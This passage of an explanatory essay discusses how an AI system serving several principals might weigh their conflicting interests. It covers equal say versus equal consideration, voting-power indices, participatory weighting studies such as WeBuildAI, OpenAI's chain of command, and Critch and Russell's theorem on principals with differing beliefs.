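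Ana gets X for the same reason, and Harsanyi's impartial observer would also choose X. But her case is less persuasive than the earthquake example. The person with the crushed leg is both worse off than the other victim and easier to help, while Ana may not be worse off than Ben or Chloe. Someone who would give both doses to the person with the crushed leg could therefore still refuse to give Ana X.

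### The argument for equal say

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from a principle close to equal consideration, that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this requires. Ana may be sure that X is worth 100 points to her, while Ben thinks she is exaggerating, and whoever settles the matter imposes one view on everyone else.

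Christiano argues that people have a fundamental interest in having their judgments respected when they disagree about justice, so a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. Giving each person one vote does this, because people can see that their votes are equal without accepting anyone else's account of the stakes.

The same principle also limits what a majority can decide. It supports basic liberal rights and an economic minimum, and Christiano holds that a vote has no authority if it clearly violates them. If Ben and Chloe voted to exclude Ana from even the next two decisions, their vote would have no authority.

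Kolodny (2014) argues in *Rule Over None II* that democracy is valuable because people who have an equal say over their shared affairs relate to one another as equals, not because it gives people what they want. On this view, Ben can object to Ana's control over a shared system even when she uses it well.

### When equal say lowers total welfare

On the common scale, Y is worth 20 points and X is worth 100, so equal say leaves the group 80 points worse off. A strict utilitarian would see no reason to accept this loss. In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Wodak discusses a reply from Harry Brighouse, who imagined a beneficent dictatorship that achieves material equality but whose subjects still lack political equality. An AI system that knew everyone's interests perfectly and maximised their sum would be a dictator of this kind. Ben could not complain that it had undercounted his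 interests, but he would have no say in what it did.

*Democracy and Social Equality* disputes Kolodny's version of this reply. It argues that unequal power does not in itself make people social inferiors, and that any connection between the two is contingent. This seems right for minor decisions. Ben is not Ana's inferior just because she has the final word on which meeting room the office assistant books. The argument is less convincing for a system that decides who gets housing or medical care, because people depend on whoever controls it.

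Equal say also has a practical justification, since others often neglect the interests of people who have no vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of African Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. The designers of an AI system can make the same mistake if they fill in Ben's column without asking him. Equal say might then produce more welfare than trying to give equal consideration based on bad estimates.

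Another practical argument comes from the Rae-Taylor theorem. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, majority rule gives everybody the highest expected utility. People can accept it out of self-interest as long as they don't know how often they will be in the majority. But if Ana knows that Ben and Chloe always agree, she knows she will get her way only when she agrees with them.

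Christiano's argument is also limited, because equal say is especially suited to what Christiano calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with everyone else's. People who share laws, courts and schools have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. Stakes are unequal in a single decision that matters ten times as much to Ana, and here Christiano's view is closer to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's than "one person, one vote" suggests. The case for equal say is therefore weakest when everybody accepts the common scale, and much stronger when people dispute it, as they usually will in real cases.

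### Persons, groups and organisations

Political institutions often give equal or nearly equal weight to groups rather than to individuals. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) reports that Germany had 15.9 per cent of the European Union's population but only about 8.2 per cent of the votes in its Council, while Malta had 0.1 per cent of the population and 0.9 per cent of the votes. In the United States, Wyoming had about 0.2 per cent of the population and 0.6 per cent of the votes for president. Other bodies, such as the Assembly of the African Union, give large and small members even more similar weights.

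The main reason to give equal weight to groups rather than individuals is to protect lasting minorities. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each have one vote, Ben and Chloe can outvote Ana on everything. If Ben and Chloe count as one group, Ana has half the weight and the system chooses Z, which all three can tolerate. Weighting by group makes sense for nations or religious communities that want to preserve their own ways of life.

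Giving each group equal weight is harder to justify when a group is just a set of people who agree. Ben has a quarter of the total weight while he and Chloe form one group and Ana forms the other, but he would have a third if Chloe came to disagree with both of them. Nothing about Ben would have changed, so it is hard to see why he would deserve more influence. Equal weights for organisations also hide disagreements inside them, since a company's managers may instruct a shared system on behalf of staff who want something else.

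Any rule that counts accounts or organisations also gives people a reason to split into more of them. Suppose the system gives every account an equal say and Ana opens a second one. On the 0-to-1 scale, X and Y now score 2 each and Z scores 2.4, so Z wins. With three accounts, she gets X. A company could do the same by registering its subsidiaries separately, and Ben and Chloe have a reason to insist they are two groups. Checking that each account belongs to a different person prevents the simplest version of this, but no equally simple test shows whether two subsidiaries are really separate.

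Giving each person equal weight is the better default, because people cannot multiply themselves and their interests are the ones at stake. A designer who wants to protect a minority can do so openly, for example by giving it a veto over certain decisions, without counting it as larger than it is.

### Who has standing

A rule that gives everyone equal weight must still specify who is included. *Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, separates three issues about inclusion: how many of a group's members may take part, whether outsiders are sometimes entitled to take part, and where the group begins and ends. For an AI system, the first issue covers children who use it, and the second covers people who never use it but are affected by it. LaCroix's framework lets a designer treat those affected people as principals.

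Equal consideration and an equal say need separate lists of people, because someone can deserve consideration without being able to exercise a say. A five-year-old's pain matters as much as an adult's, but few people would give the child an equal vote on hospital policy. Non-users often lack a say mainly because nobody has asked them.

Suppose a neighbour, Dan, would lose 90 points under X and 20 under Z, and Y would not affect him. If the system considers Dan's interests equally on the original scale, the totals become 10 for X, 20 for Y and 44 for Z, so Z wins even though Dan has no vote. If he gets an equal say on the 0-to-1 scale, Y wins with a total of 3. If the system neither considers his interests nor gives him a say, Ana gets X and Dan loses 90 points.

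Animals raise difficulties with standing, measurement and aggregation, the three steps into which Baum divides the problem. Singer argues that the size of an interest matters and the species of whoever has it does not, which gives animals standing. But a hen cannot choose between gambles, so somebody has to estimate its utilities by other means. Farmed chickens also outnumber people, so even a small weight for each could let them dominate the total. A designer has to specify much more than a weight, because, as Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* points out, aligning AI with animal welfare could mean anything from making it unprejudiced about species to making it want to end factory farming.

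Future people are even harder to include. The system's decisions may affect how many of them exist and who they are, so no fixed list can cover them all.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Even with an agreed list, equal or proportional weights may not produce equal or proportional influence. Suppose three organisations have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first organisation can pass it with the help of either of the others, but the second and third cannot pass it together, so they have the same power even though the second has 49 times as many votes.

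The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often each voter is critical, meaning that a group of supporters would win with that voter and lose without them.

| Winning group | Total votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 99 | First, second |
| First and third | 51 | First, third |
| All three | 100 | First |

The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the first organisation has 60 per cent of the power and the others have 20 per cent each. If the second and third merged, they would have 50 votes. Neither side could then pass anything alone, and the merged organisation would have 50 per cent of the power, up from a combined 40 per cent. Organisations can therefore gain power by merging under a voting threshold, whereas they gain it by splitting under a rule that gives each organisation an equal weight.

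The Banzhaf index covers yes-or-no votes, but similar problems arise when a system adds up utilities. In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl define a person's power as how much less everyone else gets when that person is present than they would if the person were absent.

On the original points, the system would choose Y without Ana but chooses X when she is there, so her presence leaves Ben and Chloe 20 points worse off. Removing Ben or Chloe alone changes nothing, so neither has any power in this sense. On the 0-to-1 scale, the imbalance reverses. The system chooses Y with or without Ana, so she has no power. Without Ben it would choose Z, which is worth 1.2 to Ana and Chloe together, compared with 1 for Y. Ben's power is therefore 0.2, and so is Chloe's. Equal weights do not give everyone equal power on either scale.

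Immorlica and colleagues look for a scale on which everyone has equal power and would gain equally from a little more of it. They prove that one exists when the number of people approaches infinity and each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal outcome. If the only issue is the temperature of a very large office, the result is the median of the temperatures people want. The proof does not give a general method for finding the result, and its assumptions exclude a small group like Ana's. They argue for equal power partly by citing the political scientist Robert Dahl's statement that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. However, that statement alone would equally support a rule that gave Ana more power because she has more at stake.

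### Weights for representatives

A developer with millions of users might ask each community to elect a representative. In 1946, Lionel Penrose argued that weighting representatives by the number of people they represent would give people in large communities too much influence.

Penrose assumed that everyone votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. In a community of 101 people, one vote decides the result when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. In a community of 10,001, it happens about 0.8 per cent of the time. With about a hundred times as many people, each member is still a tenth as likely to decide the vote. Members of both communities therefore have equal influence if the larger one's representative is decisive ten times as often. In general, a representative's power should be proportional to the square root of the population.

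Kurz, Maaser and Napel extend this to choices along a scale, such as a tax rate. They assume that representatives take the position of their community's median voter and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the representatives' positions. A member of a community of n people has a one-in-n chance of being its median voter, so the representative should now be decisive in proportion to n. But the median of a large community varies less, so it is more often near the centre, where decisions are made. Kurz and colleagues prove that, when there are many communities, weights based on the square root of population are enough to make representatives decisive in proportion to n.

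This result is fragile. If communities tend to have distinct views, large ones lose most of their central advantage and the fair weights soon become nearly proportional to population. Language groups and countries often differ in this way, so a developer who used them as communities would probably do better to weight them by population.

Wodak objects to weighting representatives by population at all. *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* observes that such systems can violate monotonicity, roughly the condition that extra support should never hurt an option, and participation, the condition that people should never do worse by taking part. For example, if 26 people in one community oppose a policy and 25 favour it, their representative casts 51 votes against it. If all 50 people in a second community favour it, their representative casts 50 votes for it. The policy loses, although 75 of the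 101 people want it. If two of its supporters in the first community had stayed away, it would have passed by 50 votes to 49.

The problem is that a representative can use the weight of people who disagree with them. An organisation's administrator does the same when an AI system weights the organisation by its number of employees, because even employees who disagree with the administrator add to the administrator's weight. Splitting a community's votes in proportion to its members' views would avoid this.

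### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

Equal standing can also apply to the choice of principles, which then determine the weights. Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to find true principles. Gabriel considers three ways of doing this: looking for values that different moral traditions share, combining people's views by voting or similar methods, and asking what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

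Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the last of these in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants were told that a larger harvest would earn a larger bonus. They chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. In the control half of the design, participants knew their own field before choosing, while in the other half they chose before finding out.

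People behind the veil more often chose to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, which had 239 participants, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those in the control group. In two later studies with about 890 participants each, the ratios were 2.6 and 2.2, which are probably better estimates. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions of the two principles and participants had to judge them from bar charts.

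The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a better field and would have gained by switching. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. Among those who had chosen to collect the most trees, the rates were similar, at 29 per cent in the veil group and 33 per cent in the control group.

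Weidinger and colleagues attribute these choices mainly to fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. However, people gave these explanations after choosing and may have been justifying their choices. The effect of the veil also persisted in a fourth study, whose participants knew that the others were bots, and it is unclear what fairness to a bot would require.

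Participants in the experiments all lived in the United Kingdom, chose between only two principles, and could earn a bonus of at most £1.50. Weidinger and colleagues suggest also testing hybrid principles, which guarantee everybody a minimum and then maximise the total, because these did well in some earlier experiments. The results are good evidence that hiding people's positions from them makes them less self-serving, but much weaker evidence about how much priority the worst-off should get.

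### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel later developed the idea of fair principles with Geoff Keeling. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they argue that two common targets for alignment are incomplete: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all give the system instructions, "follow the user's intentions" doesn't determine whose to follow, and "be helpful" doesn't determine whom to help. They also argue that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may not share its designers' values.

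One approach is to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies a similar idea to the claims of users and society, and allows the principles to vary with the activity and local customs. A hospital and a shared office could then weigh people differently without treating anyone unfairly, as long as each used principles people could accept.

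Claims can be treated fairly without being given equal weight. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients need one bed and the first has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give the first a 75 per cent chance and the second 25 per cent. Always choosing the first would give the second patient's claim no effect. But the lottery sometimes gives the bed to the patient who needs it less, which is a serious drawback when the bed decides who lives.

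Appealing to a fair process postpones part of the problem, because someone must still decide who participates and how much each participant counts. Equal say is more plausible at this stage than in individual decisions. People choosing general principles for a system they will use for years have more similar stakes than people choosing between X, Y and Z, and they know less about who will benefit.

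Even a fair process can produce principles that work badly for someone. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* therefore puts less emphasis on involving people in training and more on making systems answerable to those they affect. It compares AI systems to unelected officials, whose decisions people can accept if elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge.

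The model could more easily imagine the objections of everyone affected and answer them in advance. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that language models' simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It contrasts such simulations with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's demand for real discussion with the people affected, though a system could use both. A simulated Ben might accept Z for reasons the real Ben would reject.

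## Who sets the weights

Choosing weights by a fair process is itself a group decision, so it needs weights of its own. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on whether their system should follow equal consideration, equal say per person or equal say per group. They know these rules would pick X, Y and Z respectively, so each person values a rule exactly as much as the option it leads to. But they also need a rule for counting this vote, and each of the three produces a different winner.

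| How they count the vote | Equal consideration (X) | Equal say per person (Y) | Equal say per group (Z) | Winning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 100 | 20 | 64 | Equal consideration |
| 0 to 1, per person | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Equal say per person |
| 0 to 1, Ben and Chloe as one group | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Equal say per group |

Each rule wins if the three also use it to count the vote. Voting on how to count the vote would raise the same problem, and so on without end. This regress matters less when people broadly agree on the weights.

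One mathematical way to end the regress is to average everyone's proposed weights, use the result to weight the proposals in a new average, and repeat until the weights settle. Suppose Ana proposes 80 per cent for herself and 10 per cent each for Ben and Chloe, while Ben and Chloe both propose 20 per cent for Ana and 40 per cent for each of themselves. The plain average gives Ana 40 per cent. Averaging the proposals again with the new weights gives her 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44 per cent. Further rounds bring her to 50 per cent, and she would end up there whatever weights we started with. But this method rewards selfishness. If Ana had proposed 100 per cent for herself, she would have ended up with all the weight, because the others would give her some of theirs in every round and she would never give any back.

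In practice, people stop the regress at some point. The people affected may deliberate, a law may settle the matter, a designer may infer weights from somebody's past judgments, or a developer may simply decide.

### Asking the people affected

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people involved with a food charity designed an algorithm together and chose how much each group's vote should count. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from donors, such as grocery stores, to organisations that distribute it. Its staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to the neediest organisations could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

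The year-long study had 23 participants, drawn from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers used these answers to fit a model of each person's views, which multiplied each factor by a number and added up the results.

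Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten thought the fitted model represented them better and five preferred their own rules. One of the five chose his rules even though they predicted 76 per cent of his answers to new comparisons and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case decisions.

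When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The algorithm uses the Borda count, which gives more points for higher places, to combine the rankings. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

The researchers then had to decide how many votes to give each model. They held a one-hour workshop with five participants representing all four groups. They explained the Borda count without using the words "equal" or "democratic", and asked whether every group's opinion should have the same weight. Other participants answered the same question in interviews. All but one thought that a group's weight should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the participants' answers and divided each group's votes evenly among its members.

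| Group | Participants | Average weight chosen | Weight if each participant had one vote | Votes per participant, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 13% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 35% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 26% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 26% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave the staff the most weight, because they run the operation and know the whole system best. Fourteen put donors last or joint last, and the donors themselves agreed, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Participants gave recipients and volunteers similar weights, reasoning that recipients' opinions affect whether organisations accept donations and that volunteers deal with both donors and recipients.

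These reasons concern knowledge and responsibility more than stakes or equal standing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who base votes on stakes and reject extra votes for expertise, would presumably have given the most weight to the people who eat the food. Those people did not take part because, as Lee and colleagues explain, they usually don't know where the food comes from and the charity had no contact details for them. The staff of recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

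The regress therefore stopped with the researchers, who decided whom to invite and counted every participant's proposal equally. Because nearly everyone agreed on which groups should come first and last, counting the proposals differently would probably not have changed that order, but inviting different people might have.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity received over five months in 2018. The Gini index for donations per organisation was 0.42, compared with 0.68 for the staff's actual decisions. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5 per cent. More food went to poorer areas, yet the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

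These are clear improvements on what the staff had been doing, but they do not show what the weights contributed, because Lee and colleagues didn't run the algorithm with equal weights. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index, 0.32, so much of the improvement in evenness may have come from no longer choosing for convenience. The staff's models put more emphasis than the others on travel time and on how long an organisation had waited, so the staff's large weight may have helped to keep journeys short. However, one volunteer who considered the algorithm fair trusted the charity less after seeing how little its staff's models emphasised poverty.

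### Public exercises and official rules

Lee and colleagues planned to use the algorithm in the charity's daily work and to include the recipient organisations' clients. Researchers have since used similar comparisons for decisions with much higher stakes, such as who should receive a donated heart.

US policy for allocating donated lungs already scores each patient with a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. The weights draw on exercises in which anyone can say which of two attributes should matter more. This kind of rule stops the regress at a body with recognised authority and gives patients fixed weights they can look up and challenge. But an open exercise gives the most influence to the groups that take part in the largest numbers.

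The United States is considering the same approach for hearts. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that asking about patients' attributes confuses means with ends. Most people know whether they want fewer deaths on the waiting list, but they can't easily tell how many deaths a larger weight on distance would cause. So the researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of whole policies.

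In one comparison, the second policy would prevent 692 more deaths a year on the waiting list and add 0.7 years of life per donor. It would also mean 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Each answer rules out some of the weights a person might hold. Someone who prefers the first policy, for instance, can't care only about preventing deaths. The program chooses each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, and it needed about 40 answers per person. The resulting weights predicted 76 per cent of people's answers to ten further questions, or 83 per cent when the researchers allowed a small margin of error.

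The researchers then put everyone's weights on a common scale and averaged them. Years of life gained received a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the chance of a transplant within a year 0.12. Patients who are hard to match for biological reasons received 0.10, patients from disadvantaged communities 0.09, and short journeys 0.04.

These are weights on goals, but averaging them also gives each respondent equal weight. A policy that does best on the average weights maximises the sum of all 26 people's utilities. The average can hide strong disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than its mean, so a few respondents must have cared about these patients far more than the rest. A different group of 26 people, such as patients on the waiting list, might have produced a different average.

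In simulations based on real cases from 2019, the current US policy achieved 66 per cent of the score that a planner with perfect foresight could have reached using these weights. A policy designed to maximise the score achieved 95 per cent, but a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from pursuing the goal with the largest weight, and the exact weights on the other goals made little difference to the total. They mattered more to patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 66.2 per cent under the designed policy and 60.8 per cent under the simple rule.

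### Inferring weights from past judgments

A designer could also try to work out the weights behind decisions that somebody has already made. Officials who closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, were weighing the interests of medically vulnerable people against those of pupils and parents, even if they never wrote down any weights. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to recover such weights. A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one score for each outcome, and they assume that it has the form

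score = (w1·U1^p + w2·U2^p + … + wn·Un^p)^(1/p)

The weights add up to 1, and p determines how much priority the worse-off get. When p is 1, the formula is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes a weighted version of the product that Nash's rule maximises. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters, whatever the weights. For Ana, Ben and Chloe with equal weights, X wins when p is 1 and Z wins when p is below about 0.64.

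A single decision can't reveal both the weights and p. An official who chose Z might be using a weighted sum in which Ben and Chloe each count five times as much as Ana, or might be counting all three equally and giving priority to the worse-off. To tell which, we would need a case in which Ana was the worst off. The first official would still tend to favour Ben and Chloe, while the second would favour Ana.

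Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of people. If the weights are known and only p is missing, it grows in proportion to log n. Going from 10 people to 1,000 therefore requires about 300 times as many comparisons in the first case and 3 times as many in the second. If a random quarter of the official's judgments are wrong, the bound on the number of comparisons quadruples.

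The researchers tested the method with the utility functions of 18 participants from Lee and colleagues' study, but they simulated the judgments. They picked weights and a value of p, generated noisy decisions from them, and checked whether their algorithm could recover the original values. Its estimates of the weights improved with more data and less noise. This shows that the method works when a decision-maker follows the formula and the utilities are known. It is much weaker evidence about real officials, who may follow no single formula.

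Even a perfect estimate would only describe how somebody weighed people in the past. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning what each party prefers from the normative choice of how to combine those preferences. Inferring weights makes that choice look statistical too, but only because the designer has already decided whose judgments to copy. If the officials neglected a group, a system that imitated them would neglect it too, much as LaCroix's predictive policing system repeats the pattern of past arrests. The method is more useful for finding out what weights officials have been applying, so that the people affected can object.

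### Combining proposals by formula

In *The Last Vote*, seven groups each propose how much weight to give different threats to democracy, such as surveillance or election manipulation. The paper settles disagreements with its formula, which weights the groups by expertise and impact.

The formula multiplies each group's impact score by a factor between 0.8 and 2.0, with the highest factor going to affected communities. If two groups each have an impact score of 1 and are otherwise alike, a group with a factor of 2.0 gets about 3.3 times the weight of one with a factor of 0.8. Sahoo and Chhawacharia, who proposed the formula, set this range themselves, so in this case the regress stops with them. They accept that such choices are political and argue that writing them down lets people dispute them. This is an advantage over a hidden judgment, but it doesn't justify setting the maximum at 2.0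 rather than 3.0.

When the groups' proposals differ too much, they first have to explain their disagreement and examine how different weights would change the result. If they still can't agree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. The formula therefore matters least in the most serious conflicts, where one group in effect has all the weight. *The Last Vote* acknowledges that it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives, which is a serious gap in a scheme that gives those representatives the final word.

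### How developers rank their principals

The developers of the most widely used chatbots decide how to treat conflicting instructions, and they use ranks instead of numerical weights. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority in a "chain of command". OpenAI's hard rules come first, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model and then those of users. Default guidelines on matters such as tone come last, so developers and users can change them. For example, a user's request to be insulted for fun overrides a default guideline against abuse, but a hard rule overrides a request for help making a bomb.

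Anthropic's rough ordering of itself, operators and users, with its protected entitlements for users, works in a similar way.

A weighted sum with a fixed weight for each person cannot reproduce a rank order in every case. If a system ranks Ben above Ana and Chloe, it chooses Y, his favourite, however much Ana loses. With weights of 1 for Ana and Chloe, a weighted sum would also choose Y if Ben's weight were above about 15.7. But if Ana's utilities were a hundred times larger, his weight would have to be more than 1,600.

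A protected minimum limits the effect of the ranking. If the system guarantees Ana at least 40 points, it can no longer choose Y, and Ben's favourite among the remaining options is Z. Ana's first 40 points take priority over anything Ben wants, while any points above 40 count only if Ben is indifferent. A weight gives every extra point the same value.

The main advantage of ranks is that they need no common scale and no estimate of anyone's stakes. This suits a chatbot, which rarely knows a user's full situation, as OpenAI points out. The disadvantage is that a developer's trivial preference can override something that matters greatly to a user, unless one of the minimums protects it. Designers who use ranks therefore have to anticipate which interests will need protection, whereas a weighted sum would count any large loss that was measured correctly.

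OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to let people direct the model within limits, but it doesn't explain why developers should outrank users. OpenAI also still makes moral judgments when it writes the hard rules.

The power to change a ranking can matter more than anyone's place in it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an early version kept some rules above the chain of command, while the February 2025 version put all of them inside it, so whoever held the top level could change the rest. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote.

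OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. It collects this feedback through forms, published criticism and organised efforts to gather democratic input. Particular changes are harder to trace to the public. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes made in August 2026, including clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers and a new section on being clear about the model's abilities and limits, but do not record who asked for them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that an October update clarified the guidance on five core values, human oversight and memory.

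The order of the principals has been more stable. In the version that Mowshowitz discussed, OpenAI's platform level came first, then developers, then users. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that by December 2025 OpenAI had replaced the platform level with two levels, root and system. Developers still came before users. Lee and colleagues asked their participants how much each group should count. Inviting comments on a finished ranking is a weaker form of participation, because the developer has already answered that question.

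## Principals who disagree about facts as well as values

Applying the same weights to every decision works when the principals want different things but make the same predictions. People who share a system often make different predictions too. For example, a sales manager and an engineer may disagree about next year's demand. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When they disagree, a system with fixed weights can miss plans that all its principals would prefer.

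### Betting on a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan. Both therefore prefer the plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

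No fixed weights lead the robot to carry out this bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. The robot has already seen the cake when it acts, and the colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys it, so the scores are the same for either colour. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r).

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
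|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the cake's colour to break the tie. If it split a red cake and gave Bob all of a green one, Bob would expect 29 but Alice only 18. At 2/3 their positions are reversed, and no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

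The same problem affects Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose Ana is 80 per cent sure that a rival company will launch a product by June, while Ben and Chloe are each 80 per cent sure that it won't. The launch doesn't change what X, Y and Z are worth to them. If the system promises to choose X if the launch happens by June and Y if it doesn't, Ana expects 80 points and the others expect 8 each. All three prefer this to Z, which gives them 50, 7 and 7, so Z is no longer Pareto-optimal once the system's choice can depend on the launch.

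### How the weights change

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by the principals' beliefs at the start, if and only if there are starting weights for which the system always chooses the action that maximises

w1 × P1(observations) × E1[U1] + w2 × P2(observations) × E2[U2]

Here w1 and w2 are the starting weights. P1(observations) is the probability, under the first principal's original beliefs, of everything the system has observed so far, given the actions it took. E1[U1] is that principal's expected utility under their beliefs after updating on the same observations. The other terms are the same quantities for the second principal, and the formula extends to any number of principals.

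The system therefore judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to principals who predicted its observations well. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9:0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A green cake reverses the weights, so Bob gets it. This bet on the cake's color is the best plan for any starting ratio between 2:9 and 9:2.

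Ana, Ben and Chloe start with equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale. After a launch, their weights become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and X scores highest at 0.8, followed by Z at 0.68 and Y at 0.4. Without a launch, the weights become 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and Y scores highest at 1.6.

Every new observation multiplies the weights again, so small differences between predictions can add up to a large difference in weight. Suppose Alice gives every cake a 51 per cent chance of being red and Bob gives it 49 per cent. If 5,100 of the first 10,000 cakes are red, Alice ends up with about 3,000 times Bob's weight. An office assistant could easily make that many observations.

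When the principals share beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation. Both weights are then multiplied by the same number, which doesn't affect the choice, so the result is Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts from the principals' view before the system has observed anything. The system can choose between policies at random, so any mixture of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is also achievable. As with the triangle of lotteries over X, Y and Z, a policy on the outer edge of this set maximises a weighted sum for some pair of weights:

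w1 × E1[U1] + w2 × E2[U2]

The system scores whole plans in advance, using a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. The weights are fixed, but a plan can still favour Alice after one observation and Bob after another. Applying the same weights afresh after each observation would rule out such plans.

Suppose a coin flip that the system never sees decides how the world works. With probability w1, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and with probability w2, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. The system's expected payoff then equals the weighted sum above, so finding a Pareto-optimal policy is the same problem as finding the best policy for one decision-maker who doesn't know which world it is in.

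Such a decision-maker would follow Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. A red cake is nine times as likely in Alice's world as in Bob's, so seeing one multiplies the odds of being in Alice's world by nine, and the resulting odds are the new weights.

The coin flip is only a device for the proof. Critch (2017) warns in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the coin flip creates an artificial link between what is true and what ought to happen. Being right about the cake is no evidence that Alice deserves it. She gets it because both principals preferred that plan in advance. Critch also points out that always serving one principal and ignoring the other can be Pareto-optimal, so the principals would still have to bargain over the starting weights.

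### Experiments on a frozen lake

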